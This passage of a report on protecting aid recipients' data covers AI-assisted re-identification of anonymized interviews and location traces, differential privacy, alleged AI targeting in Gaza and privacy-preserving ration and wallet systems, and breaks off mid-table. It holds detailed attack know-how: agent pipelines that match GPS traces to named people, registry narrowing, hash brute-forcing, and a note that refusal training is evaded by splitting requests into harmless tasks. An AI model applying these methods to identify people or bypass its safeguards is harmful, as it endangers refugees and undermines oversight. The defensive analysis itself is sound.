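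Every person in the LinkedIn test had an account among the candidates, but an attacker who starts with complaint letters does not know how many of the writers can be found.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 letters and a system that correctly names 45% of the writers who have a matching public profile. It gives a wrong name for 0.5% of those writers and for 1% of the writers who have no profile. These error rates are invented, but the first row of the table is close to the LinkedIn result.

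| Writers who have a matching profile | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 100 | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 10 | 4 or 5 | about 100 | 4% |

The system's ability is the same in each row. Its precision falls sharply because each row includes more people for whom any match it proposes is wrong.

An attacker can respond by keeping only the most confident matches. From a test on Reddit accounts split in two, Lermen and colleagues calculated that their system would still find about 9% of true matches at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is very uncertain because the test included only 5,000 people without a match. To reach 90% precision at those odds, the system could wrongly match at most about one in a million such people. Even if it made no mistakes on the 5,000, its true error rate could be as high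 as one in 1,700, and then nearly all of its matches would be wrong.

A re-identification method too imprecise for research can still endanger people. A militia might raid every house on a list produced by a method that is right 31% of the time. When the right person was in the search results but the models tested by Wen and Li chose someone else, they named a specific innocent person in 82% of cases.

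### Case notes, complaints and a government's own records

Most aid recipients leave fewer traces online than a Hacker News user. A farmer who fled with one phone probably has no LinkedIn page or list of publications. Among the people in Wen and Li's test set, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors. Professors have distinctive research topics and public web pages, while many actors share the same film credits. Most aid recipients are probably even harder for a stranger with a search engine to identify than the actors. Exceptions include local journalists, activists and officials, who are also more likely to have enemies.

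A hostile government may have civil registers, school records, tax files and payrolls to search, as well as the web. Wen and Li found that once the right person appeared in a search result, the models identified them 91% of the time. The hard part was finding the right page, and a registry that lists nearly everyone largely removes that difficulty. It also removes much of the attacker's base-rate problem, because most targets will have a match in it.

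A case note about a former Afghan soldier might give his home district, his rank, the year he enlisted and the number of his children. The Afghan army and police payroll that the Taliban inherited had about half a million records. If one person in 50 came from that district, one in 20 held that rank, one in 15 joined that year and one in 8 had that many children, about four people would match the note, assuming the details are independent. One more fact, such as a brother's death, would probably identify him. A clerk could do this by hand for one note, but a language model could read 20,000 notes and turn each into a search of the payroll.

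*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an attacker like this. The researchers used a language model to write artificial medical consultations, chats and meetings about people with realistic combinations of traits from US census data. They ran the texts through anonymization tools and asked another model what it could still infer about each person. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or if fewer than five people in the United States would share the traits it inferred. An attacker can therefore succeed by narrowing the population to a few people who fit, without having to find a web page.

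On average, the tools left 44% of people identifiable when the texts gave details in standard form and 69% when the details were in unusual forms. The researchers deliberately chose people with rare combinations of traits, so these rates don't apply to a whole population. They are still relevant to aid, because case workers often write the most about people with rare combinations of traits.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on real humanitarian case notes with a real government registry, and it would be hard to do ethically. Registries in countries at war are also often incomplete or out of date, and a refugee born abroad may not appear in them. The risk from a government is therefore plausible, with good evidence for each step, but the overall risk has not been measured.

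### What removing names achieves

Removing names stops a casual reader from recognising someone and prevents a simple search for a known name. It also forces an attacker to spend time or money on each record. This helps against a curious colleague or a thief looking for a quick sale, but with AI the extra work takes little time or money.

In Wen and Li's experiment, Presidio, a common masking tool, removed names of people, places and organizations from 143 invented interviews about real people. Before masking, at least one model could identify the person behind every interview, and after masking, at least one still could for 85% of them. The tool looks for names, so it would miss an identifying phrase such as "I ran the only maternity clinic in the valley until the siege".

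Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared better anonymization methods on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, all of which had proved identifiable. They attacked each version with three models and measured how much useful content survived.

| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names with Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
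| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, which looks for each person's distinctive details and rewrites only those | 0–7 | 72–76% |

The more detailed instructions gave worse protection, probably because they also specified what to preserve. AURA did better than the older method of repeated rewriting on both measures. It first identifies which facts could reveal who this particular person is, while the older method checks a fixed list such as age, job and income. AURA also runs on open-weight models, so an organization could use it without sending case notes to an AI company. However, it starts by searching the web for identifying details, and the search itself could reveal what a note contains. An organization with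 sensitive notes would need to leave that step out or find a safe replacement.

These results are for English text. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the census-based test for Malaysia, with local names, addresses and identity numbers. A language model given either of two prompts left 23% to 29% of people identifiable on average. In Malay, Presidio left 40% identifiable, even though it deleted so much harmless text that the result was barely usable. A newer tool from OpenAI kept the text readable but left 63% identifiable. Malay has far more speakers and digital text than Rohingya, so an aid organization should expect these tools to do worse on some of its records until it has tested them.

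Another option is to replace true details with false ones. Wen and Li cut the models' average success from 75% to 34% this way, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcript errors. In a case note, this may do more harm than good, because a false date or diagnosis can mislead the next case worker.

AI companies can also train their models to refuse requests to re-identify people. Lermen, in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, expects this to help only a little, because an attacker can split the work into harmless-looking tasks such as summarising a profile. Refusal training offers no protection against modified open-weight models. Two of the five strongest attackers in Wen and Li's test were open-weight models, and three open-weight models could identify between 15% and 28% of the people from memory, without any search.

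### What differential privacy adds

Unlike every method described so far, differential privacy does not depend on guessing what the attacker knows. It mathematically guarantees that a published result would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data had been included. It is usually achieved by adding random noise.

A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, where the guarantee is very weak.

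If an organization publishes the number of households in a camp that include a disabled person, the standard method at ε = 1 adds noise that changes the count by about 1 on average. If the true figure is 2,000, this makes no practical difference to planning wheelchair ramps. But if the organization publishes the number of Pamiri households and there are five, the noise could easily change the count to 3 or 7. As with disclosure control, small groups lose the most detail, but this method's protection holds even against an attacker who knows every other household in the camp.

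The guarantee of differential privacy weakens with each release. Twenty counts about the same households, each released at ε = 1, can add up to ε = 20, so an organization needs one limit across all its publications. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about groups. An accurate count showing that most families in one village have a son in the army can endanger the whole village, including families who never answered the survey.

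Differential privacy can also be used to produce artificial microdata. Chew and colleagues used Malaysian census records to generate 400,000 invented people at ε = 5, with patterns similar to those in the real population. They still could not publish the result because the terms of their access to the census data did not allow it.

Differential privacy works badly for a single written record. A case note is useful because it describes one person, but differential privacy requires that any one person make almost no difference to the output. Li and colleagues tested a method that replaces words at random. At ε = 10, the attackers identified none of the 53 interviewees, but none of the useful content survived. At ε = 140, 59% of the content survived and the attackers identified between 4 and 10 people. The formal guarantee is meaningless at that setting, because e^140 has 61 digits and the guarantee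 covers each word separately. AURA did better in practice, although it offers no guarantee.

Differential privacy is therefore a good choice for publishing totals about large groups, but it does not protect the original records, which remain on the organization's computers, where someone could steal or seize them.

### When to withhold the data

Some data cannot be made safe and remain useful. This is likely when a record tells one person's story in detail, when the group is so small that any description singles people out, or when the probable attacker has a registry of the same population. Interviews with defectors from one army unit meet all three conditions. Rewriting them until nobody could recognise a defector would probably remove the details that made them useful.

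Withholding survey data also has drawbacks. Other organizations may ask exhausted families the same questions again, which UNHCR hoped to prevent by building a library of its microdata. Outsiders also have more difficulty noticing that an aid programme is leaving out a minority.

Organizations have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Manage Data Responsibly* suggests announcing that a dataset exists and deciding on each request for it, or sharing it with trusted partners under an agreement. An organization can also keep the records and answer questions about them, so that a researcher who needs to know how many families lost their documents gets the number without seeing the transcripts. These arrangements protect people from strangers, but they would not have helped the Rohingya, whose records reached Myanmar under an agreement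 between governments.

Whoever decides whether to publish a file also has to allow for better attackers in future, because nobody can recall it afterwards. Wen and Li's weakest model with web search, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people in their 143 test interviews, and a model from July 2026 identified 95%. A transcript that passes every test today may fail in two years, when the person it describes may still have family in the same village.

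## Pattern-of-life inference from location data and metadata

Unlike an interview transcript, which identifies people through what they said about themselves, a location trace contains only places and times, such as the masts a phone connected to or the days on which a family collected food. One entry reveals little, but a few weeks of entries can be enough to infer a person's pattern of life. Phone and payment companies keep many of these traces, so an attacker may not need the aid organization's files.

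### From timestamps to a routine

Much of the inference is simple counting. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2025) treats a phone's most frequent location between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. as its owner's home, and its most frequent location between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. as the workplace. Visits at the same time each week suggest a routine. Two people who repeatedly turn up in the same place within minutes of each other may know each other, especially if few others go there. When a routine stops, the person may have left, fallen ill or died.

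In the following invented case, an intelligence officer has obtained three sets of records about a refugee camp.

| Records | What they contain | What the officer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Registration file | A couple with two children live in Block C. The husband is 29, and an armed group now controls their home town. The file gives both adults' phone numbers. | Home, family ties and a link to the town |
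| Distribution log | The husband collected food every second Tuesday at about 9:10, up to 3 March. On six of seven occasions, a man from Block F came within five minutes of him. On 17 March, both men's wives came instead. | A routine, an association and two absences |
| Mobile-money records | The husband withdrew cash near the camp until 6 March. On 20 March, his wife sent money to an unfamiliar number, and someone withdrew it in the home town. | He left between 6 and 17 March and went home |

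The officer may well conclude that the two men have joined the armed group, even though the records are just as consistent with two cousins going home to bury a grandparent.

The phone number causes most of the harm here because it links the file of names to the file of movements. The aid organization created the first two sets of records and could have left out the exact collection times, but the third set belongs to the phone company.

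### How few points single a person out

Researchers measure this risk as "unicity", the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out by a few points chosen at random from their trace. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of 1.5 million phone users.

Critics replied that the datasets in such studies were too small. El Emam and colleagues estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of phone records from one million people. Each record gave the hour and the mast, which placed a phone within about one square kilometre. They drew random samples of different sizes and measured how quickly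 unicity, the share of people singled out, fell as the samples grew.

The share of people who could be singled out fell slowly as the population grew. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million, where four points singled out 98%. On the same data, El Emam's method used the result for two points and 200,000 people to predict that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%.

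Farzanehfar and colleagues had no data on a whole country, so they used a statistical model, which estimated unicity at 93% for 60 million people when an attacker knows four points. This may be too high, because the same model gave about 99% for 20 million people, more than the 98% they measured for one million, and adding people can only lower unicity. When they varied the model's inputs, the estimates for 20 million ranged from 43% to 100%. They also proved a lower bound for 60 million people of 22% with four points, or 87% with five. The proof assumes that people move independently of each other, which families fleeing together do not. Still, even 22% is far above the 5% re-identification risk that, according to Farzanehfar and colleagues, the Centre for Humanitarian Data considered acceptable.

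Unicity alone does not identify anyone, because an attacker still has to learn the four points from a source such as dated photographs, receipts or an informer. The studies also chose points at random from each trace, whereas a point recorded at a food distribution is shared by the hundreds of people who were there that morning. If one mast serves a whole camp, its records cannot distinguish residents by place, but they do distinguish those who leave, who are often the people a hostile party is looking for.

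### Why blurring the data helps so little

Recording the district instead of the street, or the day instead of the hour, makes people harder to identify, but the data must be blurred a lot before this helps much. Suppose, for illustration, that each combination of place and hour matches one person in 1,000, and that the points are independent. Four points then match one person in a trillion, so a second match among a million people is very unlikely. If the data is blurred until each point matches one person in 100, four points still match only one in 100 million. If each point matches one person in ten, about 100 of the million will fit all four, but the attacker can undo this by learning four more points.

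Neighbours often work in the same area, so real movements are not independent, but measurements also show that unicity declines slowly as data become coarser. According to the survey *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019), de Montjoye and colleagues found that this decline follows a power law, so each doubling of the coarseness of places and times removes the same fraction of the remaining unicity. If that fraction were 5%, halving unicity would take between 13 and 14 doublings, making the data more than 10,000 times coarser. The survey also reports that hiding the last 1% of people, those with the most unusual movements, may take blurring that is orders of magnitude stronger than hiding the first 1%.

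*There goes Wally* (2018), a study of a European operator's records for a whole country, found that blurring reduced the risk, but that a little location information from a single day could still be enough to pick out a trace.

Publishers of location data have also tried hiding where and when it was collected. One public dataset covers 100,000 phone users in Japan over 75 days, with positions on an unlabelled grid and days numbered from zero. Mishra and colleagues compared the density of users on the grid with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying each rotation and mirror image, and found that the grid covered Nagoya. They then looked for weekdays when people behaved as they did on weekends. They found five, which matched Japan's public holidays only if the first day was 15 September 2019. A sudden drop in movement on day 27 confirmed the date, because Typhoon Hagibis struck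 that day.

The researchers used ordinary statistics to recover the dataset's real locations and dates. With these restored, 68% of users had a combination of home and workplace that nobody else in the dataset shared. Adding one more regularly visited place raised the figure to 91%. A typhoon revealed the dates in this dataset, and an evacuation order or an air strike would probably date a trace from a war zone just as clearly.

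Adding random errors to each position did not solve the problem either. With errors on the scale of a kilometre, the city was still recognisable. Random errors also protect a home less when it is recorded repeatedly, because they tend to cancel out. If each of 75 nightly readings is off by about a kilometre in a random direction, their average will typically be off by little more than 100 metres. Mishra and colleagues also tried replacing locations at random, but the settings that kept the data useful for analysis protected almost nobody.

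Even counts of people can reveal individuals' movements. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017) describes an attack on tables that give only the number of people in each area at each time. Because most people move predictably from one period to the next, the attack can link the counts into individual paths. Its accuracy was 73% with half-hour periods and, surprisingly, 82% with three-hour periods. An aid organization that wants to publish attendance figures should therefore prefer one total per site per month to more frequent counts.

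### From a trace to a name with AI

Until recently, identifying the person behind a location trace took a skilled analyst. In 2007, the researcher John Krumm used two weeks of GPS data to infer where 172 drivers lived, then looked up the addresses in a telephone directory. He named about 5% of the drivers this way.

In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) gave a similar task to AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of GPS data around each person's real home and workplace, if they had one. The agents found the places where the points were densest at night and during working hours, converted them to addresses and checked a federal register for the number of dwellings in the building. They then searched directories, company websites and social media for someone who fitted both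 addresses.

The agents named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. The researchers checked manually and found that public sources were sufficient to identify 25 of the 43, so the agents correctly named 72% of those who could be identified. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. At that price, 10,000 traces would cost about $22,400 and require no supervision.

The sample was small, and Switzerland has unusually good public registers. Many of the 43 lived in houses with only one household, while a GPS point in a camp may fall among a dozen tents that aren't listed in any directory. The simulated traces also centred on home and work, which makes both easier to find than they might be in real data. However, an attacker with a stolen aid registration file would have the names, shelters and phone numbers of people in the camp, and could use them to identify people as the agents did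 with the Swiss registers.

Inferring traits from movements seems to work less well. *HiCoTraj* (Xie, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) turned the movements of 6,000 simulated people into written diaries and asked two small language models to guess their age, income and education. The better model chose the right age group out of four 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the right income bracket out of six 29% of the time, compared with 17%. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are little guide to what a well-equipped agency could do today. Anyone with a map could also guess some traits without a model, such as religion from regular Friday visits to a mosque or poor health from weekly visits to a clinic.

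### Records that phone and payment companies keep

In their 2018 study, Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues trace which records arise from aid work and who can get them.

| Activity | What it leaves behind | Who may hold or obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and text messages | Sender, recipient, time and location | Phone company, state agencies, anyone able to intercept the signal |
| Messaging apps | Contacts, phone and SIM identifiers and sometimes location, even if the messages are encrypted | The app's owner and its other companies |
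| Mobile money | Parties, time, place and amount, often repeated in an unencrypted text message | Phone company, police, intelligence agencies, central bank, apps that can read texts |
| Bank account | Time, place and size of each transaction, sometimes with a photograph from the cash machine | The bank, others in its group, credit bureaus, units that investigate financial crime |
| Smartcard | Time, place, amount, shop and sometimes the items bought | Card provider, bank, outside evaluators |
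| Social media | Contacts, interests and device details, from which others can infer ethnicity or politics | The platform, advertisers and whoever buys or receives its profiles |

Companies have changed their products and terms since 2018, but networks still need a destination to deliver a message, and banks still need to identify the recipient of a payment. Encryption can hide the content of a message but not everything about its delivery.

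Some of these records reach more parties than an aid organization might expect. A refugee who opens a bank account may unknowingly choose a bank in the same group as the one they used at home. Their old bank can then learn which country they are in, and agencies in the country they fled may be able to get this information from the bank. In Lebanon, an analysis of WFP's smartcard scheme revealed cardholders' new locations and general movements. Social media platforms can also profile someone who has no account, using data from their friends' accounts.

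Sending text messages about aid is itself a risk. If an organization texts every recipient on the morning of a distribution, the phone company can reconstruct much of the recipient list from the sender's number. The main recommendation in ICRC's *The price of virtual proximity* is to map who can access which metadata, and for how long. An aid organization has to do this before the programme starts, because it cannot delete the records that phone or payment companies keep. It can only avoid creating those records or try to limit what the companies do with them.

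### AI-supported targeting in Gaza

For years, armed forces have used metadata to choose targets. In 2014, Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and the US National Security Agency, said, "We kill people based on metadata." Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues quote this as a warning to aid organizations.

The most detailed public allegations about AI and targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected members of armed groups. According to The Conversation, a second tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerts the military when a marked person returns home, often to their family. Such a tool applies the night-time home inference described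 above to decisions about when to bomb someone.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and was right about 90% of the time. Fortune (2024) could not verify these unnamed sources' claims. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one of them said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly checking that the person was male.

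Human Rights Watch (2024) examined both systems and two others. One monitored the evacuation of northern Gaza by tracking mobile phones, and the other, the Gospel, lists buildings to attack. Human Rights Watch drew on statements by Israeli officials, material the military published, media reports, and interviews with experts and journalists. It concluded that the tools use Palestinians' personal data, but called its information incomplete and could not document when, where or how extensively the military used them.

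The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, in a statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). In a later reply to the Washington Post, it said that its AI tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate, The Jerusalem Post reports. The IDF (2024) describes the tools on its website, in an article last updated in October 2026, as a kind of data processing that armed forces and other organizations use worldwide.

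Both sides say that the software combines intelligence and that people approve the strikes, but they disagree about how carefully those people check. Calling Lavender a database does not resolve this disagreement, because an officer can treat an entry as a decision. The six officers' accounts of their own work are substantial evidence that some units checked very little. They cannot establish how the whole military behaved throughout the war, and the records that could are secret. Most of the public evidence dates from 2024, so the systems may have changed since then.

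Nobody has publicly shown that Lavender, the Gospel, "Where's Daddy?" or the phone-tracking tool used an aid organization's records, but nobody outside the military can rule it out, because the military has not published a full list of the tools' sources. Access Now and its co-signatories say that the military's AI systems run on mass surveillance of Gaza's entire population, and that the data exposed in the WFP breach is exactly the kind that fuels the targeting of civilians. The app had also asked families how often and when they had moved. The groups' fear about how this data could be used is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the military has the data. The WFP breach happened in May 2026, so the stolen records cannot have contributed to the strikes that Abraham's sources described two years earlier.

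The military might also learn about aid recipients without obtaining any aid records. If it can track phones across northern Gaza, it can presumably see when hundreds of them are in one place for a food distribution.

### When the pattern fits the wrong person

A pattern-of-life system looks for people who behave like known fighters, and some civilians also behave this way. An aid driver crosses front lines, visits many homes, stops at warehouses and calls local commanders to ask for safe passage. A doctor may travel at night to areas where fighting has just taken place. A fighter's brother sleeps at the same address, attends the same funerals and calls the same relatives.

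The system can also follow the wrong person when a phone changes hands. One of Abraham's sources said that a target might have given his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger, according to Common Dreams. The reported check that a target was male would not catch this error if a son or brother had the phone.

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, it wrongly marked about 3,700. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites +972's report that the military considered this error rate tolerable. RUSI found no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. That count leaves out relatives and neighbours killed in a strike on someone's home.

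The Israeli military argues that compiling more information makes targeting more accurate. This is often true, since a hospital's staff list could clear a doctor whose movements look suspicious. But more data of the same kind may not help, because another month of location records would only show an aid driver at more front lines. It can make sense for aid organizations to share some planned staff and vehicle movements with armies so that they can recognise aid workers. Sharing data on recipients for the same purpose would give a party to the war a list it could use to find them.

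Errors also occur earlier, when identifying the person. In the Swiss test, the agents matched one trace to the wrong person and, in another case, chose the wrong household because they inferred the wrong house number. A gap in a trace is especially easy to misread. In the invented camp, the husband's withdrawals might have stopped because he had sold his phone.

### Defences that act on traces

The easiest defence is to record times less precisely. An organization can log that a household collected its March ration, without the day or minute. In the invented case, this would have hidden the link between the two men and made the date of their departure much less certain. Exact times can reveal signs of fraud, such as 200 cards used at one shop in ten minutes, so an organization that needs them can check them soon after each distribution and then delete them. It can also announce distributions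 by radio, loudspeaker or notice board instead of text message.

Attendance at an aid site reveals less about a person when the site serves many groups. If only one minority collects food at a site, anyone seen there probably belongs to it. Including other groups in a cash programme, as Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues suggest, likewise makes participation less revealing. This costs money if some of the extra people need help less, and a larger shared site can mean a longer walk and a longer queue, both of which are dangerous in a war.

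Short retention is better at hiding routines than at preventing people from being singled out. A year of fortnightly distributions leaves 26 entries per household, while a four-week retention limit leaves two. Two entries show hardly any routine, so a break in it is much harder to see. But they may still single someone out if they are precise. In the Japanese data, where each point was a small area and a half-hour, one random point singled out about 13% of users and two singled out about 97%. Short retention therefore needs to be combined with recording times less precisely.

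Offline transactions avoid creating some records. Cash in an envelope and paper vouchers create no phone company records, although staff who carry cash risk robbery. Systems in which recipients carry a token can also check entitlement without a central log of visits. A smartcard may offer less protection than it seems to, because the shop's terminal can store the time and place of each purchase and upload them later.

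When a programme needs a bank or phone company, the contract is the main chance to limit what happens to the data. Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues advise organizations to find out who owns the company, then negotiate a ban on sharing data within its group, a short retention period and the removal of location data where possible. Governments sometimes relax their identity checks. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, aid organizations persuaded the government and central bank to accept the identity details people had already given for their SIM cards, instead of the fuller checks that mobile money normally required.

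A contract cannot override a law that requires the company to keep records or hand them to the police. It also doesn't usually cover the location records that a phone creates whenever it contacts a mast, whether or not its owner receives aid. An organization can avoid adding to those records by not requiring people to have a phone.

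## Aid systems designed to hold less data: prototypes, proofs and measurements

At a food distribution, the organization has to check whether each person is entitled to a ration and whether their household has already collected this month's. A central database of names, entitlements and past collections makes this easy, but an intruder or a new government could also use it to learn who received aid, where and how often.

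Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and the German research centre CISPA, mostly with the ICRC, have designed aid systems that do the same checks with much less data. One controls the distribution of fixed rations, another lets families spend a budget in shops, and two check for people who register twice.

### Why hashing ID numbers fails

A common shortcut is to replace each ID number with its hash. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same number always gives the same hash, so two organizations can compare hashed lists and find the people on both, apparently without revealing the numbers. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) reports that some aid organizations already compare registrations this way, and cites a pilot in Nigeria.

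Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but an attacker can still recover every number in a list of hashed nine-digit numbers by hashing all one billion possible values and looking for matches. An ordinary laptop can compute ten million hashes a second, so hashing every value takes 100 seconds.

An organization could choose a deliberately slow function. If each attempt took a tenth of a second, one processor would need about three years to finish, but 1,000 rented processors would need little more than a day. Adding a secret key to the calculation works better, but every organization that wants to compare lists must hold the same key, and one captured laptop could expose it.

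Hashing a name together with a date of birth allows far more combinations, but a government can hash its own population register and look for matches. Hashing also misses many duplicates. "Fatima" and "Fatema" have different hashes, so a clerk's spelling can hide that two records describe the same woman.

### Rations on a card

The system that Wang and colleagues built with the ICRC keeps each household's entitlement on a smart card, a plastic card with a small processor. In their threat model, the distribution point may try to identify recipients, and recipients may try to collect twice. A monthly distribution works like this:

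1. At registration, staff load the household's entitlement onto a card, which generates a random secret. Other family members can get copies with the same secret.
2. At the distribution point, a reader sends the card the current month and a list of blocked cards. The card refuses to continue if it is on the list or has already answered for that month.
3. The card combines its secret with the month to calculate a tag. It sends the tag, the entitlement and a digital signature to the reader.
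4. The distribution point's computer checks the signature and looks for the tag among those it has already seen that month. If the tag is new, staff hand over the food.

If a brother arrives later that month with the family's second card, the card produces the same tag and staff turn him away. The next month, the family's tag is different, and nobody at the distribution point can link it to the old one. The cards and readers work without an internet connection.

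Auditors still need proof that the food went to real households. For each collection, the card therefore produces a commitment, a number that fixes the amount without revealing it. For m bags of rice the commitment is g^m × h^r, where g and h are public values and r is a random number that hides m. Multiplying the commitments for five bags and three bags gives a commitment to eight:

(g^5 × h^r₁) × (g^3 × h^r₂) = g^8 × h^(r₁ + r₂)

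The distribution point gives the auditor the total and the sum of the random numbers. The auditor multiplies the signed commitments and checks that the product matches these two figures, without learning what any one household received.

Wang and colleagues proved that when two households have the same entitlement, the distribution point cannot use the data their cards send to tell them apart. But if only one family in the village is due 13 bags, staff can recognise it every month. An organization could round entitlements to a few standard sizes, though this would require extra food or leave some families short.

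The proof also doesn't cover the case where only one of the two households is on the blocklist. Someone who held the registration desk's blocking codes could add a single family's code to the list and see whose card stopped working. The desk has to keep these codes, matched to households, so that it can cancel cards. Anyone who seizes the desk's files may therefore learn who registered, even though the files don't show when anyone collected food.

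In tests on a real smart card, the calculations at distribution took about 0.8 seconds, and checking a list of 512 blocked households took another 3.3 seconds. Together, these steps take less time than handing over a sack of rice. But the checking time grows in proportion to the list, which gets longer whenever a family loses a card or needs a new entitlement after a birth or death. The ICRC's largest programmes can involve more than 300,000 households a year. If 2% of 300,000 households needed new cards, the list would have 6,000 entries and each check would take about 40 seconds.

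The researchers also built a version for recipients' own phones, which also finished within seconds, even with 1,024 blocked households. In the card version, every card contains the registration desk's signing key, so an attacker who extracted it from one card could invent any number of entitled families. Each family's tags would still be unlinkable, because they depend on that family's own secret. The phone version avoids the shared key by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but only people with a suitable phone can use it.

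### Biometrics on the card

A card alone does not stop someone who has stolen or bought it from using it. Staff could ask for a fingerprint, but checking it against a central database would bring back the problem that the cards solved. The ICRC's biometrics policy offers a solution. It says that biometric templates, the numerical summaries that a computer compares, should be stored on a device that the recipient holds whenever possible. It treats central databases of templates as highly risky.

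In the token system, the card can hold the template and compare it with the finger itself. The distribution point then receives only the result, match or no match, provided that nobody has tampered with the scanner. An armed group that steals one card gets at most one person's template, and would have to break the card's protections to read it. The Taliban, by contrast, inherited whole biometric databases in 2021.

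Matching on the card cannot prevent coercion. If a local commander waits outside and takes half of everyone's rice, each card will still show a valid collection.

### A family budget for several shops

Fixed rations are useful in the first weeks of an emergency. Later, many families prefer to choose what to buy, and their spending supports local shops. Cash would allow this, but it is dangerous to transport, and a bank would have to collect identity details. Luvison, Chatel and colleagues (2024) therefore designed a smart-card wallet, described in *A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution*.

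The difficult part is sharing one budget across a family's cards, which cannot communicate with each other. If the father spends $20 in the morning, the mother must have $20 less to spend in the afternoon. The wallet solves this with a shared, encrypted database of balances that every approved shop can access.

When the mother buys cooking oil for $4, her card fetches the family's balance through the shop's terminal, checks that it is high enough, subtracts $4 and writes the new balance back. If the shop could see which entry the card opened, it would soon recognise the family. The card therefore uses oblivious RAM, a technique that hides which entry it reads or changes. In the simplest form, the card downloads the entire database and writes all of it back. The download is small because each balance takes only three bytes, so 10,000 balances come to 30 kilobytes before encryption and other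 overheads. Larger programmes can use a form that handles only part of the database at a time.

The card then signs a proof of payment. At the end of the period, the shop adds up its sales and claims the total from the aid organization, which checks the total using the same kind of commitments as the token system. Each proof has a unique tag, so a shop cannot claim the same sale twice.

The threat model assumes that shops may cheat for money, and that shops, auditors and the organization's own offices may try to find out what people buy. The proofs show that a shop learns the price of a purchase and that the family can afford it, but not the family's identity, balance or earlier purchases. A shopkeeper can still recognise a customer's face.

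One exception is a shop that secretly restores an old copy of the database, which could help it tell families apart. Cards can detect this, so Luvison and colleagues promise protection only against attackers who want to avoid being caught. That probably includes a shopkeeper who would lose the contract, but it may not include an intelligence service that runs a shop for one week.

A compromised card would also do more damage than in the token system, because every card holds the key to the whole balance database. Someone who extracted the key could read every family's balance, listed by household number, and compare copies of the database over time to see when each household shopped. With the registration file, they could also match household numbers to names. Smart cards are built to resist key extraction, and the proofs assume that they do.

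Luvison and colleagues built a prototype and judged it practical for medium-sized programmes. For each purchase, the card only has to read and update the balance and make one standard digital signature. They estimate that the privacy-preserving payment systems Zcash and Platypus would take several minutes per purchase on a smart card. The main practical disadvantage is that shops need a connection to the database. The token system works offline, but two distribution points then have to exchange their lists of tags to detect that a family has collected at both.

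### Catching double registration with biometrics

Both card systems assume that each household registers only once. Where people have no reliable papers and no village elder to vouch for them, an organization may want to compare new applicants' fingerprints or irises with those of everyone already registered. Storing biometric templates on cards doesn't help with this check, because someone trying to register again won't bring their first card.

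*Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) splits the check for duplicate registrations between the registration station and a "biometric provider", such as the organization's headquarters in another country. The station scans the applicant, and the two computers jointly check whether the scan matches anyone in the database. This reveals only a yes or no to the station and nothing about the person to headquarters. If the applicant is new, the system adds their biometric template to the database in protected form and the station deletes the original scan.

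The threat model assumes that the station and headquarters follow the protocol and do not collude, though each may try to learn from what it sees. An attacker may break into either one, but not both at the same time. If fighters seize the station, headquarters can refuse to take part in further searches, so the fighters cannot use the captured database to check people at a roadblock.

The researchers built three versions:

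- **Secret sharing** splits each template into two halves that are individually random. For each bit, the station might hold 1 and headquarters 0, and only the combination reveals the real value. The two sides can regularly refresh their halves, so that a half stolen in March does not fit one stolen in May.
- **Homomorphic encryption** allows calculations on encrypted data. The station holds the encrypted templates and headquarters holds the key.
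- **Trusted hardware** keeps the templates in a protected part of the station's processor, which accepts a search only with headquarters' signature.

| Version | Database and scans | Computing time per check | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
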